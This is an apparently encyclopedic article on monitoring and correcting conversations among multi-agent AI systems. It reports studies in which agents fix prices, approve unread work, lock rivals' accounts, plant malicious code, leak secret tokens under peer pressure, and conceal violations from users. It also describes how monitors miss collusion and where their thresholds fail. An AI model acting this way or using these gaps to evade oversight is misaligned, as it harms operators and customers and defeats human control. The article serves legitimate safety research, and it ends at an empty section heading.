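# Intervening in conversations between AI agents to suppress harmful coordination

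## What it means to intervene in a conversation between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps. It plans, uses a tool or sends a message, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task. When several agents work together, much of what each one reads comes from the others. Intervening in their conversation means changing what they read, or who takes part, so that they behave differently from then on, without retraining the models. For example, someone might post a correction in the agents' group chat, a program might hold back a message before it arrives, or an operator might shut one agent down.

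Groups of this kind are still fairly new in ordinary business. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups and found few that deliberately connected agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools, some of which start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. But agents also interact without anyone planning it, through a shared calendar, document or codebase. Reid and colleagues count any set-up where one agent can affect what another does or knows as a multi-agent system.

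### How one agent's message acts on another

Before a model produces its next message, it reads one long text called its context. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent. It also includes the task, the agent's earlier work, the results of its tools, and any messages from other agents. The software that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built for *Aligning AI Teams* runs teams of agents in a typical way. Each agent has its own context and cannot see the others' private reasoning. When one agent writes to another, the software puts the message in the recipient's queue, later appends it to the recipient's context, and calls the model again. Two agents can run on the same model and still behave differently because their contexts differ.

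Nothing in that text forces the model to treat one passage as an order and another as information. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can write a database query so that text from a stranger never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. A line hidden in a job applicant's CV that tells the screening system to approve the candidate may therefore work. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers try to counter it by teaching models which instructions take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has included a "Chain of Command" for this purpose. David C thinks such training can reduce the risk but not remove it,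 because the underlying technology doesn't distinguish orders from information.

An agent is more likely to follow a message from a fellow agent than the hidden line in the CV, because it is supposed to work with the sender. Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to assume a request from upstream has the operator's approval, and that they also lean towards whatever position most other agents seem to hold, which is called conformity.

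Still, an agent can refuse what another agent asks it to do. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 49 hazardous tasks to a "principal" agent that could pass them on to a subordinate with tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the principal passed on 33 of the tasks, each time after removing or rewriting the harmful part, and the subordinate refused 32 of those anyway.

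The same is true of a corrective message, which is text that someone inserts to move the agents back towards what their operators intend. It can change behaviour for the same reason that a bad message can, but it is only one passage in a long context that still contains the messages it is meant to counteract.

### Chains, group chats and message boards

How far an inserted message reaches depends on which agents read which messages. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied chains in which downstream agents see only what their predecessors produced. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the subordinate likewise read the principal's instruction but not the original request or the principal's reasoning. The operator of a chain can read and compare all three, which no agent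 inside it can do. Changing the message one agent passes to the next changes what every later agent has to work with but doesn't affect the earlier agents.

In a group chat, every member can see both a bad post and its correction. But the chat may be only part of the conversation. The AI Village, a public experiment that Kozobarich followed as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, began with four agents that shared a group chat, email and online documents. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list in the Village, and a Claude agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. According to Reid and colleagues, the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four agents searched for it for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents were mistaken rather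 than hostile, but the case shows that a correction in the chat may achieve little while the supposed evidence remains in a shared folder.

Agents check a message board at different times, and newcomers can read old posts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that hunted for software flaws, each on its own virtual computer, and coordinated through a shared forum. Whoever runs the forum can read, edit or delete any post. Deleting a post does not remove it from the contexts of agents that have already read it, and the operator may not know which agents those are. The operator may not even know that a board exists. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how OpenAI agents attacking the company Hugging Face made a hidden board out of filenames.

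The ways someone can intervene depend as much on who owns the agents as on their layout. A company that runs every agent can read their contexts, and often their private reasoning, and can stop any of them. When the agents belong to different organisations and meet on the open internet, an outsider may only be able to post a reply.

### Hostility and harmful coordination are different things

Hostile dispositions and harmful coordination both call for intervention and are easily confused. A hostile disposition is a tendency to disregard or harm people or other agents, which researchers measure through answers, language or actions. Harmful coordination means agents working together towards something that their operators forbid or that hurts others, and it can happen without any ill will. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game in which each sold goods bought at the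 same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, in friendly and businesslike messages. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Hostile acts can also grow out of an ordinary assignment. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that the obstruction they met was deliberate. They locked one another's accounts and planted malicious code under false names. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs reached a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never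 settled.

Agents can also write harmful things without acting on them. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) uses the term "toxic agreement" for agents that mirror and amplify one another's harmful statements, which may or may not lead to any action. Some evidence suggests that what agents write can differ from what they do, though it comes from tests of compliance with dangerous requests, not of hostility. In Ying and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, acting as a subordinate with tools, fully complied in its text with 49% of the hazardous tasks but made a malicious tool call on only 35%.

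A monitor is a person or program that reads the agents' messages or internal states and decides whether to act. A monitor that looked only for angry language would have missed the price-fixing agents, and a message urging kindness towards people would probably not have changed their behaviour.

### Who can step in, and what they can do

An invented example helps distinguish the options. Four agents, A, B, C and D, answer customers of an electricity company. Each has its own customers, and they swap advice in a group chat. D posts that customers waste everyone's time and that the agents should close complaints unread. B agrees, and A and C have not replied.

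The company's supervisor could step in. People bring judgement and authority, but agents produce messages faster than anyone can read them. The company could instead use a safeguard model, a separate AI model that watches the group and may also act on what it finds. It can keep pace with the agents, and if the company places it between sender and recipients, it can act before a message arrives. But it may share the agents' blind spots, which is why Anderson wants monitors to be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. The third possibility is another participant, either a fifth agent or C with new instructions. A participant ordinarily has no special powers, so it has to persuade the other agents.

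The mildest intervention is to add a message. The supervisor writes that closing complaints unread breaks company rules and that B should reopen any it has closed. All four agents read this, but D's post and B's agreement stay in their contexts.

If the safeguard model had withheld D's post, A, B and C would never have seen it. The post would still be in D's own context, and unless someone told D about the block, D would carry on as if the others had read its proposal. The safeguard model could also rewrite the post so that the others read only that there are many complaints today and that D would welcome ideas for handling them faster. This would keep the useful part of the post, but the others would be answering words D never wrote, and anyone who later studied the chat would need a record of the change.

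The operator can go further and stop D, or replace it with a fresh copy. A fresh copy that starts by reading the chat history will see D's proposal and B's agreement, so replacement makes most sense when the history is cleaned as well. Among their controls for stopping errors from spreading, Reid and colleagues list a more thorough option, which is to save the state of the agents at intervals and return all of them to the last good save. In the example, this would also remove B's agreement and any honest work the agents had done since that save.

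Finally, the company can change the agents' rules. It might let agents post only to the supervisor, or assign C to check closed complaints, with the power to reopen them. It might also set its complaints software to keep every case open until it has had a reply. This rule holds whatever D writes and whoever agrees, though an agent could still satisfy it with an empty reply. David C recommends safeguards like this, which do not depend on a language model, because they limit what a misled model can do.

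### Why testing each agent is not enough

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard argument against relying instead on thorough testing of each agent before it joins a group. Developers test AI systems in isolation, but agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude, and none of these can happen in a test with only one agent. Even capable agents that serve their own users faithfully and have very similar goals can produce disastrous results together. A group can also have abilities that no member has, such as carrying out a cyberattack in which each agent performs one harmless-looking step.

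A small failure at Anthropic shows that agents can cause problems collectively without any of them meaning harm. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Frequent requests are a reasonable tactic for a single agent, so someone testing that agent alone would have had little reason to flag them. Copies of one model also tend to adopt the same tactic at the same time.

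*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later compared single agents with teams running the same model, using ten consulting assignments and two software projects in which profit conflicted with ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams served the business goal better but scored lower on ethics. On the consulting assignments, where an AI grader scored ethics from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, or 2.27 points higher after the researchers excluded every case in which the model had refused the job. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also rated the single agents' work as more ethical. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so an agent that intervenes by objecting from inside the group can be cut off even when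 it is right.

Ying and colleagues found that delegation raised the share of hazardous tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out in full from 31% to 78%. Part of that rise may come from pressure, since the delegating agent also had a deadline or high stakes written into its system prompt. The share fell from 20% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the delegating agent mostly refused or removed the harmful part. So a group can be more or less harmful than its members, and results for a single agent are a poor guide to which it will be.

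Srinivasan and colleagues found the same unpredictability within a single model. When teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, the share of cases it caught was about 59 percentage points lower than for a single agent's program. When the teams built a news recommender, scored on how little misinformation it promoted, they did only 3 points worse than a single agent.

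The sepsis result also shows a limit on what intervening in a conversation can do, because the agents in those teams hardly conversed. A manager agent divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The harm arose without any agent persuading another. Each coder kept to its own part, and the teams less often tested the finished program, noticed the harm or tried to fix it. Across the five models in the study, those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Adding a group chat helped some models and not others. The most reliable remedy was to change the rules so that one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could alter anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before the work began.

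None of these comparisons measured hostility towards people, but they support the broader claim that good behaviour in one agent does not guarantee good behaviour in a group. Tests of groups are still rare. In August 2026 Anderson found only two examples in the reports that AI companies publish with their models: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated contest between agents running vending machines.

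## How hostility and rule-breaking pass from one agent to another

Suppose agent C in the electricity company's group chat had always handled its complaints properly, but starts closing them unread after reading D's post and B's agreement. This is spread if the messages caused the change without any retraining. The hostile tone of the chat may have made a hostile reply from C more likely. C may have adopted D's point of view and lost sight of its own job, or it may have copied B after seeing it close complaints. But C's model or instructions might also have caused the change without any influence from the other agents, in which case a correction in the chat would not address the cause.

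Telling these apart requires running the same agent on the same task with and without the messages, which only some of the research does. Much of the rest records what agents wrote on public platforms, where agents choose what to respond to and people write the agents' instructions.

### Continuing the tone of the conversation

Language models learn from human writing, in which insults tend to draw more insults, so a context full of hostile posts makes a hostile reply more likely. That reply then adds to the hostility other agents read. Developers also train models to stay polite when provoked, but how well that training holds varies by model.

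The largest records of tone come from Chirper.ai, a social network launched in 2023 on which every account is an agent. A person describes an agent's character and interests, and the agent then posts, comments and follows others by itself. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, collected more than ten million posts and comments by about 75,000 of these agents. They scored the English posts and comments with an automatic toxicity detector and counted the highest-scoring tenth as toxic. Because they could not see what each agent had read, they treated an agent as exposed to a post only if it had commented on that post.

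Agents that had replied to many toxic posts were more likely to have written toxic replies than agents that had replied to equally many non-toxic ones. The severity of the toxic posts made no significant difference. Simple classifiers predicted with about 87% accuracy whether an agent would turn out toxic, using only the number of toxic posts it had replied to.

Contagion is one possible explanation for this, but there are others. An agent that comments a lot meets more toxic posts and also has more chances to write something toxic. Consistent with this, the probability of toxic replies also rose with the number of non-toxic posts. Agents chose where to comment, so quarrelsome ones may have sought out quarrels. A substantial share of the toxic replies appeared under posts that were not toxic. Coppolillo and colleagues found that agents that often replied to toxic posts with toxicity produced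 less of it unprovoked, and vice versa. They suggest limiting what the reactive agents read and checking what the others write.

There are also signs that agents influence one another more slowly. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) followed 32,000 Chirper.ai agents from April 2023 to May 2024. The agents' posts gradually moved away from the descriptions people had given them. When one agent followed another, their writing grew more alike the longer the link lasted, with similarity rising about sixfold in a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents that started without descriptions, which makes it less likely that similar descriptions explain the trend. Hashemi and Macy describe their evidence as consistent with social influence but not as proof of it. Both studies also concern old models. In Coppolillo and colleagues' data, almost half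 the text came from a single open model with 34 billion parameters and about a third from GPT-3.5.

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, tested whether toxicity in one agent's message predicted toxicity in the other's next message, and found little evidence that it did. One agent played a prison guard, and the other played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations of 19 messages each, using five open models. Two of the models mostly failed to hold the conversation, for example by speaking as the wrong character, so the researchers excluded them. For the other three, the test gave a significant result in at most a quarter of the conversations in any scenario. Where toxicity was present throughout, it usually stayed level or peaked early and then fell.

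The guard's assigned personality mattered much more. Compared with a guard whose instructions specified no personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points and a respectful one lowered it by about 12. With only nineteen messages, a test of this kind could have missed a weak reaction. But a peaceful prisoner did not calm an abusive guard, and guards were, if anything, slightly more toxic when the prisoner was peaceful. This suggests that one polite participant may not calm another whose hostility comes from its system prompt.

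### Mirroring a partner until the role is lost

Besides picking up its partner's tone, an agent can abandon its assigned role and start to speak or decide as its partner would. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (*Echoing*, 2025) call this "echoing". The team, from the software company Salesforce, ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents. In most of them, a customer's agent negotiated with a seller's agent over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools and saw only the other's messages.

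The customer's agent begins by asking questions and stating what it needs. As the conversation goes on, the seller's language fills more of its context, while the instruction to represent the customer stays at the beginning. Eventually the agent writes a message that should have come from the seller. In one example, a customer's agent proposed a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it without pointing out the mix-up. The first such message came at turn 7.6 on average, and the risk rose as conversations got longer. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the original instructions have less influence as the context grows, but they did not check this by examining the models' internal workings.

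Rates depended heavily on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Another language model judged the full transcripts, and it agreed with human reviewers in about 91% of the cases they checked. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often than those that did not (32.8% against 37.7%), and making them reason longer changed nothing. Telling the customer's agent outright that the hotel's revenue was not its concern did not eliminate echoing in the most susceptible models. An operator could easily miss the echoing, because the affected conversations still ended in a completed deal.

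The most effective remedy that Shekkizhar and colleagues tried was a two-field form in which the agent, for every reply, first stated its role in a few words and then wrote its message. The software passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9%, but that figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers did not test the form on the Gemini models, which included the worst case, because those models could not combine it with tool use. They also tried refreshing the agents' roles every few turns, which made the conversations disorderly. A short reminder that the agent writes for itself may therefore disrupt a conversation less than one from outside.

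None of these agents were hostile, and the study measured only the loss of a role. The result would matter for hostility if the role was to protect someone. If C's job is to speak up for customers, and it gradually starts talking like an agent whose job is to clear complaints, the group loses its only objector without another agent ever arguing against C.

### Copying what peers do

In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes a controlled experiment at the security company Check Point that tested the influence of peers' arguments separately from that of their actions. An agent in a finance team had to write a report, but its instructions forbade it to open the folder containing the file it needed. It could comply only by reporting that it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers wrote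 all the teammates' messages themselves, which let them repeat each situation hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They also adjusted the scenario, aiming for the agent to break the rule about half the time if left alone, but the actual starting rate was 33% in one series of runs and 44% in another.

In the first series, teammates tried to talk the agent into opening the folder, and it became less likely to do so:

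| What the agent read on the board | Runs in which it opened the folder | Starting rate in that series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teammates insist that the restriction no longer applies | 11% | 33% |
| Teammates argue that the benefits outweigh the cost | 9% | 33% |
| A teammate asks for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate agrees to comply, then opens the folder | 48% | 33% |
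| Four teammates do so | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates do so | 98% | 44% |

The teammates who changed their minds first posted that they would respect the restriction, and later that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to follow them. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule had as much influence as these invented ones.

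Both conditions contained examples of rule-breaking, because the teammates who insisted also claimed that several of them had already read the file. The result therefore does not show that agents resist arguments and follow examples. The other teammates differed in that they had first sided with the rule. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like a sign of new information, while a teammate who urges a violation from the start is easy to recognise as applying pressure. The few explanations the agent gave fit this idea. The agent cited an unverified message on the board saying that the restriction had been lifted, which it may have found more believable once its teammates began to act on it.

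Numbers probably matter too, because of agents' conformity, which De Marzo and colleagues also observed in work that PsyPost describes.

In more than 400 violations that followed at least one change of mind, the agent never named a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. According to Gizmodo, some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident did cite their peers to justify themselves. But an operator who asks an agent why it broke a rule may not learn what influenced it, and has to look at which messages it read beforehand.

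Check Point tested only messages that urged an agent to break a rule, so applying its results to corrections is partly guesswork. The agent rejected its teammates' arguments because they conflicted with its instructions, and it called the rule "categorical". A corrective argument would agree with those instructions, so the agent may not resist it in the same way. An agent that had already accepted the group's view might still see the correction as pressure.

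If changes of mind persuade because they seem to reflect new information, an agent that broke the rule and then publicly returns to it could be more convincing than one that never broke it. In the electricity company's chat, for example, B could announce that it had reopened the complaints it closed. Consistently setting a good example seems to have limited influence. In the runs where no teammate changed its mind, the teammates presumably followed the rule throughout, and the agent still opened the folder 44% of the time.

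*「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, in the Japanese trade publication @IT, points out that the finding about arguments also rests on one model in one scenario. Other agents have complied with direct requests. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping a token secret. The 24 other agents on a forum had the solution, but they demanded the token and asked newcomers to run an unknown script. The coding agents handed over the token in 15% of these trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary forum.

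Unlike the peers in Check Point's experiment, these peers offered something the agent badly needed in exchange. Results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. When asked directly, all 43 agents that had given up the token to join the forum admitted it, though only 8 had told their users unprompted. Check Point's agent fell short in naming the cause of its act, which is harder to check than an admission of the act itself.

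Peers' urging may also have more effect when other influences support it. The South Korean newspaper 서울신문, in *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026), reports an experiment by researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere. They gave six models office tasks and varied three influences: a fellow agent that recommended skipping safety steps, memories of past exceptions to the rules, and a boss who wanted approval left until later. Agents improperly disclosed confidential information in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. Since a pair could include the boss's order, these figures do not show how much the fellow agent contributed.

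### Breaking a rule together without spread

An experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang at Stanford and Georgia Tech shows why several agents can break the same rule without one leading the others astray. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, pairs of agents worked through ten tasks and checked each other's results. The rule was that an agent could approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters, and the agents could send at most 1,000 per turn, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. The pair earned points when a verdict matched the truth, and since most of the work was correct, approving it unread usually earned points.

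Across ten models, the agents colluded in 94% of these sequences, but in different ways. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, they openly agreed to approve each other's work in 90% of trials. In the most common pattern with GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent took the risk and received the points, and the other then followed, as in Check Point's experiment. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided independently to ignore the rule, without discussing it. Blocking the messages might have stopped the open agreements but could not have prevented these independent decisions. Changing the message limit or the rule would have removed the reason to collude in all these cases.

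The rule in this experiment was unusually easy to rationalise away because no agent could both follow it and do the job. But unsafe practices also spread between working agents outside such designs. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* lists this spread among the failures found when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents with email accounts, file access and lasting memory.

### When people are the target

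Some agents on Chirper.ai were hostile towards people. Hashemi and Macy ran a widely used toxicity detector on the agents' posts and found that 31% of the agents had posted something toxic at least once. Humans were a major theme of the toxic posts, and the main hashtag for that theme was #killallhumans. Posts about humans contained less joy than posts in general, but more optimism and somewhat more anger, disgust and fear. When the researchers scored each agent's attitude to humans, the agents formed two camps, one strongly negative and one strongly positive, with the positive camp using hashtags such as #SaveHumanity. Linked agents became more alike over a year, but the network did not converge on hostility.

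These measurements of language don't show whether agents would treat people worse. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using a classic task from social psychology. They placed 64 agents in two groups that differed only in their label. An agent then divided points between two recipients by picking one of 13 options, where more for one recipient meant less for the other. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents consistently favoured the one from their own group.

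The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human. It could persist when the agents were unsure whether they were dealing with people. Wang and colleagues also brought it back by planting false beliefs in an agent's profile or memory about whether the other group was human. They think models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which takes effect only when the agent believes a human is present.

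This experiment shows that an agent's treatment of others can depend on who it believes they are. Other agents' messages could change such a belief, but no hostile message passed between the agents here, so the experiment does not demonstrate spread. If D had written that most of the complaints came from automated test accounts, C might have closed them without any ill will towards customers. A message urging kindness would then be less useful than one establishing that the complaints came from real people. None of these studies has tried that, and points in an allocation task are very different from serious harm.

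Hashemi and Macy tested a simple remedy for toxic posts, which they call Chain of Social Thought. It adds a step to the agent's prompt asking it to consider what harm a post could do. They asked 500 agents that had posted toxic material whether they would share one of their own toxic posts again. The half that received the extra step were 43% less willing. This is about the closest that research on Chirper.ai comes to testing a corrective message, but it measured only what the agents said they would do. Each agent also judged a single post, which is easier than doing so in the middle of a quarrel with others joining in.

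### Hostility that people write into agents

Some of the hostility that appears to spread between agents comes from the instructions people give them. Hashemi and Macy trained a program to predict whether an agent leaned for or against humans. It scored about 80 out of 100 using only the agent's original description, and only about 83 when it also used the posts and opinions of linked agents. Coppolillo and colleagues tried to find out how many of the agents that were toxic without provocation had descriptions that called for toxicity, but the percentage they give contradicts the conclusion they draw from it, so their data don't answer the question.

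Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, attracted wide attention in early 2026. In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) analysed 228,684 posts from a seventeen-day period on the site and classed 18.28% as harmful. Most of the harmful posts were classed as manipulative writing, a category that covers anti-human rhetoric, false urgency and demands for obedience. 10a Labs cautions that this category is probably too broad. Openly toxic posts (harassment and hate) made up 3.7% of all posts, and explicit attacks, such as attempts to steal passwords, about 1.5%.

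People influence much of this material. Owners write configuration files that set out what their agents on Moltbook believe, how they talk and when they post. A person can also bypass the site's check for agents and post directly from an agent's account. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts in bursts, with a peak of about 5,000 in one minute. It also cites an analysis by Li (2026), who estimates that people may influence most of the active accounts and argues that people directed the site's well-known hostility towards humans.

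The agents also matter, because they keep posting and replying when their owners are away, and an instruction that one person wrote can reach thousands of other agents. A reply in the thread might keep some of those agents from adopting the instruction, but it would not change the configuration file of the agent that posted it. Only the owner, or someone with the owner's access, can edit that file.

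## How a monitor decides that a conversation needs correcting

A person or a program has to notice D's post in the electricity company's chat before anyone can answer it or stop D from writing more. Most automatic monitors take something from the conversation, such as the text of a message, and score how suspicious it is. If the score passes a threshold, they raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones.

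A monitor's inputs limit what it can find. Some of the systems below look for mistaken agents and others for agents that intend harm, and a system that is good at finding one kind can be useless for finding the other. None of the experiments measured hostility towards people.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. If the agents exchange 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, the monitor flags 95 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the messages it flags are harmful.

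If one message in ten were harmful, the same monitor would raise 9,500 true alarms and 900 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. Researchers often test monitors on collections in which half the messages are attacks. The share of correct alarms in such a test is a poor guide to the share in a workplace where almost every message is harmless.

The operator could pass each alarm to a second monitor with the same error rates. That would leave about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones if the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. Two similar language models would probably misclassify many of the same messages, so the gain would be smaller. A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a reminder in the chat, but it can waste hours of honest work if it stops an agent, so it makes sense to set a higher threshold for drastic responses.

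False alarms also build up over a conversation. With a 1% chance per message, and independent errors, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit this. The monitor starts with a running total of 1. After each round it multiplies the total by a number computed from the new evidence, chosen so that its expected value is at most 1 while no agents are colluding. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that, in a harmless conversation, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A monitor that raises the alarm at 100 can therefore check any number of times without exceeding that 1% limit, but it usually needs more evidence before it reacts. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method on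 a large scale, and the guarantee fails if harmless conversations differ from the assumptions built into the monitor.

### Reading what the agents write

The most obvious signal is the wording of a message. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes "Sentinel Agents" that watch a conversation shared by several agents and report to a "Coordinator Agent", which decides what to do, for example to cut off the sender. A Sentinel Agent placed between sender and recipients can hold a message back. If it only receives a copy of each message, it causes no delay, but the other agents may have read the message before anyone reacts.

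Gosmar and Dahl built the second version, with three components:

- Four fixed text patterns match typical attack phrases, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions.
- A behavioural check looks for bursts of more than eight messages in ten seconds, repeated probing and messages of abnormal length.
- A language model reads each message in context and gives it a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of five kinds of attack. It flags a message if the score for prompt injection reaches 0.7 or any other score reaches 0.5.

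They tested these on 1,000 messages written by another model, Grok 4.7. Half of the messages were attacks. Most of these were malicious, such as attempts to steal data, misuse tools or pose as someone else, but 100 made false, unsupported or invented claims. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately tricky, such as those that quoted an attack to discuss it.

The text patterns caught 26% of the attacks, all of them from the group rated easy, and flagged 10% of the harmless messages. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless messages. It found every attempt to steal data but only 68 of the 100 attacks involving false or invented claims. Adding the text patterns to Gemma caught no further attacks and raised the false alarm rate to 17%.

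At Gemma's rates, the 100,000 messages in the example above would produce 84 true alarms and about 11,400 false ones. Ordinary messages are probably easier to judge than the ones in this test, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice, but the number would have to be far lower before a person could check every alarm.

The threshold mattered almost as much as the model. With the same settings, the smaller Qwen3 8B caught only 43% of attacks and looked far worse than Gemma. Gosmar and Dahl then chose new thresholds using half of the messages and tested them on the other half, where the share of attacks Qwen caught rose from 40% to 69%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. An operator who swaps one safeguard model for another therefore needs to set the thresholds again.

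A monitor must also be fast enough for a live conversation. On a laptop, Gemma took more than nine seconds per message, which is too slow, while the text patterns and the behavioural check took well under a millisecond.

Almost all of these messages stood alone, so Gosmar and Dahl also ran the two faster components on 100 longer conversations. The behavioural check flagged 40 of the 50 hostile conversations and 25 of the 50 harmless ones. Those 25 were all the harmless conversations in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question.

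They did not test collusion, which can be hard to detect from the wording, as it was in Anthropic's pricing game. D's post plainly proposes neglecting customers, but none of the five kinds of attack covers such a proposal. To catch it, the company would have to tell the safeguard model what the company's rules are.

### Noticing that an agent is unsure

A monitor can also look at how certain the model was when it wrote a message. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A model about to name one of ten suspects is confident if it gives one of them 97%, and guessing if it gives each about 10%. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each option. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely.

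Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use uncertainty to predict when a group of agents is about to fail. Their "rogue agent" is a confused agent whose errors cause the group to fail, so the monitor is designed to detect error rather than malice. They tested the monitor mainly on a detective game in which one agent knows what the culprit looks like and another has descriptions of ten suspects. The two agents exchange questions and answers until the first agent names a suspect, which ends the game whether or not the answer is right.

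Each time an agent mentions a suspect, the monitor computes the entropy and two other statistics on how the probabilities are spread, and it keeps the highest value of each. A small classifier can combine these values with the number of turns played to estimate the probability that the current game will succeed. Barbi and colleagues trained it on 210 games, labelled only by whether they ended in success. If the estimated probability falls below a threshold, the software erases the exchange and the agents start again.

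One reset raised the share of games won by 6 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 10 to 11 points with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. In a version of the game where every agent knew the suspects and each held a few facts about the culprit, the gains were 4 to 7 points. The largest gain was 17.4 points, with Llama in games with fourteen suspects and two resets.

Barbi and colleagues also used GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish that collapses if they catch too many. Fish already caught cannot be put back, so the software erased only the latest discussion. Groups running on Qwen 1.5 110B kept the stock from collapsing in 55% of games with this intervention, compared with 35% without it. That comparison covers only 20 games, and each figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

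Some of the improvement could come from having a second try. To check this, the researchers repeated the detective game with a poor monitor, which chose worse moments to reset games. Qwen 2.5 won 59.8% of games with no resets, 62.0% with the poor monitor and 70.1% with the best one, so the timing accounted for most of the gain. They also tried redoing only the step of the agent that had triggered the alarm, leaving the conversation in place. Qwen then won 56.6%, no better than without intervention. This suggests that the problem lay in the conversation the agents were still reading, and that correcting one agent may not be enough to remove it.

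Barbi and colleagues read through 50 alarms and found that an agent had given false information in 48% of them. In 16% an agent kept asking about the same suspect, in 8% it had lost track of its role, much like the echoing agents at Salesforce, and in 4% it had forgotten something it had been told. They found no fault in the remaining 24%. About three in four alarms were justified, probably because failure was common in this game. Even justified resets had a drawback, since resets made the average detective game 1.4 to 1.9 times as long.

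This kind of monitor needs a record of past successes and failures to learn from, which can be hard to obtain if failures do real damage. It also relies on the agent being uncertain. If D shows no uncertainty when it posts that complaints should be closed unread, the monitor would not raise an alarm.

### Finding the odd one out

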